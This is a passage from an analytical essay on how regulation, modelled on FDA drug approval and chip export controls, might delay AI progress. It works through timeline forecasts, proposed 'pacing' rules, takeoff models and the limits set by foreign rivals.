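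Medical devices offer some support for this gradual approach, since approval times fell by about 40% once the FDA had learned enough to publish guidance. But learning can be slow. With drugs, the FDA took about 12 years to accept bone density as a substitute measure. AI benchmarks are also substitute measures, in their case for real-world harm, and researchers have far less data to check them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough, which is an argument for stricter rules at the start.

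In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, sees more to copy from the FDA, though it takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. It argues that regulators have most power before a product goes on sale, because the company needs their approval to earn anything from it, whereas rich companies often treat fines as a routine expense. Approval also forces companies to produce evidence they would otherwise not collect.

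Doctors learned far more about stents from trials than from everyday use. Follow-up after approval has also often been poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of the 85 promised follow-up studies within five years.

Everyday use might reveal more about AI than it did about stents, because developers can record how customers use their models. In Grennan and Town's model, better monitoring after launch weakens the case for long trials. But someone has to study the records, and the company has to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, which it can do if the model runs on its own servers but not once people have downloaded the files.

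AI Now thinks FDA-style approval fits specific applications, such as software that screens job applicants, better than the general models underneath. Nobody can list in advance every harm a general model might do. Requiring approval only for applications built on the models would probably do little to slow the frontier, since companies could keep training larger models. For the same reason, it would do little about dangers from the models themselves, such as hacking. AI Now also concedes that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition. An approval regime for AI could entrench the few developers that already lead, much as the 1962 law favoured the largest drug companies.

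Castro rejects pre-approval altogether in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written in May 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He argues that pre-approval would delay models, let politicians decide which ones reach the market, and help foreign rivals. He wants Congress to give more money to the government's AI testing centre, which companies work with voluntarily.

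His warning about delay is plausible, but his example is extreme. He cites safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years, but the FDA typically decides on a new drug in under ten months. The length of a review depends heavily on staff and on what evidence the regulator demands, so a government could choose a short one. Keeping it short would be harder if a scandal made officials cautious.

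His point about politics has better support, because ministers rather than safety assessors halted GM crop approvals in Europe. Drug approval has been more predictable, perhaps because the FDA has a legal standard and a reputation to protect. An AI regulator without an agreed test of safety would at first be more like the European ministers than the FDA.

Castro's argument about foreign rivals depends on what the rule covers. A rule on sales in the United States would bind a Chinese company selling there as much as an American one, just as the FDA's rules bind foreign drug makers. American companies would be at a disadvantage only if the rule also stopped them from selling abroad, or if Americans could easily get unapproved foreign models. Americans could easily get them because developers in China and elsewhere publish models that anyone can download, which is not possible with drugs. The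 best of these models were still some months behind the leading American ones in late 2026, so a review of a month or two would put American companies at less of a disadvantage than a year-long review.

Abiri argues against the idea that oversight kills innovation. Part of his evidence is that the FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and deadlines. This shows that a well-funded regulator can work faster, but not that innovation is faster with a regulator than without one.

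He also cites British financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision and then raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose which companies took part and presumably chose promising ones, the same problem Chandra and colleagues had with breakthrough drugs. His environmental examples are further from AI. California's clean-car rules created buyers for electric vehicles, whereas an approval rule creates buyers only if people trust approved products more.

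China is his best example. Its regulators held Baidu back for months, but most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones over the same period, which is evidence against the claim that any check before release cripples an industry. But China's rules concern models offered to the public, so its experience is weak evidence about the effects of limits on training. Chinese developers were also catching up, which is easier than leading.

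### Could AI work move abroad?

After 1962 American drug companies moved many early human tests abroad, but their laboratories mostly stayed. AI companies say they would move too. According to Abiri, OpenAI told a British government consultation in 2025 that companies choose where to train models based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Those founders may not move, and any who want lighter rules have a reason to say they might. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy.

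AI development is in some ways easier to move abroad than a clinical trial. A regulator may not accept a trial run in another country, but a model works equally well wherever its developer trained it, and the developer can sell it over the internet from anywhere. Researchers also move between countries. In 2022, 47% of the top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China, and many of them worked elsewhere.

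Data centres are much harder to move than clinical trials, which can use hospitals that already exist. OpenAI has estimated that a single five-gigawatt data centre could cost $100 billion. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, by the estimate Abiri uses. A company facing strict American rules on training could not replace that capacity abroad within a year or two. It could build its next data centres elsewhere, so relocation would probably begin with new construction and affect where training happens only later. Companies can also rent computing power in other countries, as Chinese developers have done.

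The supply of advanced chips also gives governments a kind of control that no drug regulator has had. The United States already restricts which chips Nvidia may sell to China. It could in principle allow sales to other countries only if their data centres follow similar rules. That would make a limit on training harder to escape than the limits on stem-cell research. Carpenter and Ezell think that common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread across borders. They note that Europe's drug rules grew stricter and moved towards America's, so countries do not always compete by lowering standards. But drug makers wanted to sell in America, and a government that mainly wants powerful models for its own use would have less reason to match American rules.

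US restrictions on chip exports to China are the closest thing to a test of whether limiting AI work in one country holds that country back. Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips, renting computing power and looking for more efficient methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. It was trained on H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia had made for China. The reported training cost was $6 million, though the full cost of development was probably much higher. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

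Abiri concludes that the restrictions do little to preserve a lead, but the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but gaps shrink on any test once the leading models approach full marks. There is also no comparison group to show how fast Chinese developers would have advanced with unrestricted access to chips. Abiri also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found more research spending and patenting among those affected by the controls. But those companies make chips rather than AI models, and some of the extra spending may have gone on redesigning products to get around the rules. The restrictions may well have slowed Chinese AI, but they did not leave it years behind.

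## Forecasts of AI progress that depend on regulation

A forecast of when AI will reach some level combines a view of the technology with an assumption, often unstated, about what governments will do. Some forecasters ignore regulation, others describe what would follow if governments adopted a certain policy, and a few calculate how long a particular rule would delay the date. All of these are conditional forecasts, which hold only under some assumption, such as no new regulation.

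### Forecasts that leave regulation out

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

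The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple version of the calculation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles the speed of coding, so the gain (the speed-up minus 1) is 1. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that the milestone requires a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, a figure that does not account for the effect of any new law.

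The group had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that there would be none. Its dates are now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Its members find this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

Even this condition can fail without any law. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. If the Automated Coder arrives later than forecast, separating the effect of such delays from the forecasters' errors will require an estimate of what would have happened without the delays. Economists faced the same problem with drugs.

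Other forecasters extend recent trends. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters to estimate when AI could do almost all AI research. Governments regulated AI lightly while those trends were forming, so forecasters who extend them assume that regulation will stay light.

Expert surveys can also contain unstated assumptions about regulation. Two panel members might both expect a technology to be ready in 2032 without a treaty, but one answers 2040 because she expects a treaty to delay it. Their answers differ even though they agree about the technology. The panel's median is therefore hard to interpret unless the organisers told members what to assume about government action.

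### Whether forecasters omit the largest factor

Critics object that regulation could matter more than anything in these models. If governments delayed advanced AI by 20 years, a forecaster could be right about the technology and still miss the date by that much. Governments tightly restrict nuclear power and human cloning, and advanced AI depends on chips from a few very expensive factories, which are easier to control than ideas. Governments can also act quickly, as many did in 2020 when they closed much of social and economic life within weeks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might progress beyond human level, lists regulation and deliberate slowdown among the plausible influences on timelines, although it notes that a country acting alone would be working against its economic and military interests.

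Technical uncertainty is also very large, so regulation is not clearly the largest factor. METR found that changing one technical parameter in an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The group has since reduced its reliance on that parameter, but its members still disagree. One member, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance that the milestone arrives by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A ten-year delay would matter more to someone who expects the milestone in 2028 than to someone whose range already runs to 2049.

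The group's approach is reasonable as long as readers remember that its date assumes no slowdown. A policymaker deciding whether to slow AI needs to know what would happen without a slowdown. Someone planning a career or a pension needs a forecast of what will actually happen, so they have to allow for regulation separately.

### AI 2040 as a date that assumes a policy

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", so 2040 is not its forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

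In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines whether such a deal could last. In Gan's summary of the deal, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres.

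Gan points out that each country's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumed could catch up with the frozen frontier. In his example, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. The other country then has less time to react, so it has to spend more on monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side.

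Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months, and a verified commitment by both sides to do more safety research would extend it to 25.5 months. Both are shorter than the plan's 60-month pause. Gan's figures suggest that the plan's date depends on keeping a deal as well as signing one, but they are illustrative assumptions and do not show that the plan would fail.

The politics are also doubtful. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Kokotajlo thinks a good plan is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the scenario assumes, without saying so, that political leaders will come to see AI as a race to superintelligence with China. The reader also thought a government with this view might take over the AI companies, a possibility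 missing from the scenario.

### Models of particular rules

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. The following month, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four rules that the United States could adopt alone.

| Rule | Example | What it would restrict |
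|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | All training of more capable models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Work on capabilities, which would get about 5% |
| Age limit on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Use of the newest models to build their successors |
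| Cap on risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors | Whatever the assessors consider too dangerous |

The nine-month rule would have the most effect if AI began to improve itself quickly. It would allow faster progress than the minimum shares at first, but slower progress once models became very capable. Companies might dispute when a model had "finished" training, since they often keep modifying it.

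Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates the effect of such rules on dates. He models the "takeoff", the period between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, with half of a company's computing power going to capability research, he assumes it lasts 18 months, a figure from the group's August post. If the company devotes only s% of its computing power to that research, the length in months is

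T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/s))

The formula is based on the assumptions that a company's computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles the speed of research.

| Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | 18 months |
| 25% | 22 months |
| 10% | 28 months |
| 5% | 33 months |

Cutting research computing power by nine tenths would less than double the length of the takeoff, because a company that moves slowly at first has many more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as an extra 5% of computing power, bringing the total to 10%. By Gan's formula, the minimum shares would then delay the end of the takeoff by about ten months.

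Growing computing power also shortens the delay from a pause. In Gan's model, a company that stops for a year at the start of the takeoff has four times as much computing power when it resumes. By his equations, it finishes only about five months late.

These results depend on companies continuing to acquire chips at the same rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines what would happen if they could not. It argues that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, grows in proportion to computing power. Under OpenAI's projected spending on computing, AI that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The study did not model regulation, but a limit on chips or data centres would also restrict computing power. It assumes that AI cannot improve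 itself through better software alone. If AI could, the delay would be shorter.

The length of the takeoff without any rule is even less certain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that medians from the AI Futures Project's model range from 9 to 18 months, while its forecasters' 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A ten-month delay is therefore small compared with the uncertainty about the takeoff's length.

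A rule's effect also depends on how many companies it covers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that complete the takeoff in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under a common limit chosen in their joint interest. The gap is large partly because he assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which gives the companies a strong reason to slow down together. One company slowing down alone achieves much less. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

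Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that covers all frontier developers. In September, he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), adding that "progress will still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation, including a waiting period before a new frontier model may help improve the next. Parekh reports that Amodei suggests the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days.

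### Doubts about pacing

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, considers "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. It warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new medicines, and that nobody should do it lightly. It reports mixed evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's tests suggest that progress has sped up with its recent models, but as of August 2026 independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up.

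The think tank proposes that governments decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power into safety research or useful applications. The plan would not slow research before then. In a shorter version of the argument, Fist and Khan add that a government with no plan might react to a crisis with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

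Forecasters therefore need to specify the baseline when they say a rule slows progress. The think tank expects that even "paced" AI might improve much faster than it does today. Suppose automated research triples the rate of progress and a rule then cuts that rate by a third. Progress would still be twice as fast as today, so a milestone could arrive earlier than current trends suggest even though the rule slowed progress.

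### How different rules change a three-year forecast

The table shows how different rules would change the date of a milestone that is three years away at full speed. A lasting cut reduces the rate of progress until the milestone arrives.

| Rule | Calculation | Time to milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 years | None |
| Lasting 35% cut | 3 ÷ 0.65 | 4.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Lasting 60% cut | 3 ÷ 0.40 | 7.5 years | 4.5 years |
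| 35% cut that ends after two years | 2 + (3 − 2 × 0.65) | 3.7 years | 0.7 years |
| 75-day wait before each of four models | 3 years + 4 × 75 days | At most 3.8 years | At most 10 months |

The delay from a lasting cut in the rate of progress grows faster than the cut. A 60% cut causes almost three times the delay of a 35% cut, and an 80% cut would make three years of progress take fifteen. A temporary cut delays progress by its size multiplied by its duration, so a 35% cut for two years delays it by 0.7 years, and a 60% cut for one year delays it by 0.6 years. Forecasters therefore need to estimate both how much a rule will slow progress and for how long.

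The ten-month delay from the waiting period is an upper limit, reached only if all research stops for 75 days each time. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could keep working with its previous model. If research were 20% slower with that model than with the new one, each wait would delay progress by 15 days, and four waits would delay it by two months. His range of 60 to 90 days per wait gives an upper limit of 8 to 12 months for four models.

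### The limit set by foreign rivals

A national rule delays a country's own companies, but companies elsewhere can continue. Suppose the leading country adopts the lasting 35% cut, so its companies reach the milestone after 4.6 years. An unregulated rival that is six months behind and works independently reaches it after 3.5 years. The rule therefore delays the worldwide frontier by six months instead of 1.6 years. However strict the rule is, it cannot delay the world by more than the leader's head start over that rival. The same reasoning applies if companies move their work to a country without the rule.

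This limit does not hold if the rival's progress depends on the leader's. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It says that much of China's progress comes from training models on the outputs of American ones and from using methods discovered in America. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives another reason for the lag, which is the difference in spending on computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

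Chinese companies that take a year to cover six months of American progress are moving at half speed. If a rule stopped American companies for good when the milestone was three years away, and Chinese companies kept to half speed after drawing level, the Chinese companies would need one year to catch up and six more to reach the milestone. The American rule would delay the milestone worldwide by four years, because it would take seven years to reach instead of three.

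That example probably exaggerates the delay, because the United States would be unlikely to hold back while China overtook it. The group expects American companies to speed up again if China came close, so it thinks a national rule could delay progress by at most a year or so. Chinese developers might also get more chips. In Gan's model, a rival with as much computing power as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. But a rival that caught up would have nothing left to copy and might slow down. Gan calculates that copying accounts for 81% of the rival's progress at first, but he set his model to match the group's one-year estimate, so his figure does not independently confirm that estimate.

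An international agreement avoids the limit if it covers every country that could reach the frontier. AI 2040 gets its ten-year delay from such an agreement.

### The chance that a rule exists in time

A rule delays an AI milestone only if a government passes and enforces it before the milestone is reached. The average delay is the chance that the rule passes, times the chance that it is then enforced in time, times the delay it would cause if enforced. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the method.

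| | Chance of passing in time | Chance of enforcement if passed | Delay if enforced | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National waiting period | 40% | 50% | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| Agreement between the United States and China | 10% | 50% | 10 years | 6 months |

The waiting period could delay the country's own companies by up to ten months, but a rival six months behind limits the worldwide delay to six months. The agreement is much less likely but adds five times as much to the average delay. It would hardly change a median date, because there is a 95% chance it would not be in force. A forecaster's published median may therefore not show that they considered the agreement carefully. A range of dates, or separate dates with and without the agreement, would be more informative.

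How quickly the United States could act is disputed. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on its August blog post replied that no existing law clearly gives the government this power, and estimated that it would take four to six years for Congress to pass a new law and for an agency to write and enforce the rules. On that estimate, a milestone three years away would arrive before the rules took effect.

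Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The history of other technologies partly supports both views. Congress passed the 1962 drug law less than a year after foreign officials linked thalidomide to birth defects. But the EU's 2014 regulation on clinical trials took effect only in 2022, and its 2026 law on gene-edited plants will not apply until 2028.

Enforcement could also fail after a law passed. Outside auditors would need to see how a company uses its computing power and most advanced models. METR already has employee-level access at Anthropic, but other commenters noted that this access is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it just when an audit threatened to stop its training.

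The chance of regulation also depends on how fast AI advances. The Institute for Progress expects the public to demand action if automated research starts causing serious harm. Rapid progress could therefore make strict rules more likely while leaving less time to write them. Forecasts would capture this connection better if they estimated the chance of regulation separately for fast and slow AI progress, instead of using the same chance for every possible date.

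### Why the percentages from other fields do not fit

The 35% and 60% cuts in the example are similar to two earlier results, but neither result is an estimate for AI. American stem-cell output fell 35 to 40% below the expected level after 2001, and Peltzman attributed the loss of about 60% of new drugs to the 1962 law.

We cannot infer how long regulation delayed the best product from how much it reduced the number of products. If a rule made companies drop their least promising drugs, the number of drugs could fall by 60% while the most important ones arrived on time. Similarly, AI companies might release 60% fewer models without slowing work on the most capable one. A rule could also block the most important training run while barely changing the number of models released.

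A rise in research costs does not translate directly into a delay either. The 1962 law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which would halve the number of new drugs on a fixed budget. If a rule doubled the cost of AI research, each unit of computing power would do half as much research. By Gan's formula, the takeoff would then last 22 months instead of 18, because computing power keeps growing and research speed depends only weakly on it. His assumptions could be wrong, but any conversion from costs to dates needs similar ones, and the drug studies cannot provide them.

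The stem-cell figure also describes American output relative to other countries, and researchers could not detect a fall in worldwide output. Using it to forecast the worldwide AI frontier would ignore foreign rivals, who might be only months behind.

The stem-cell slump lasted only a few years, after which output largely recovered. That is a temporary setback in a field with decades of work ahead, but the same few years could cover an entire AI forecast. If AI progress slowed by 35% for three years, a milestone originally three years away would arrive about one year late, even if progress then returned to full speed.
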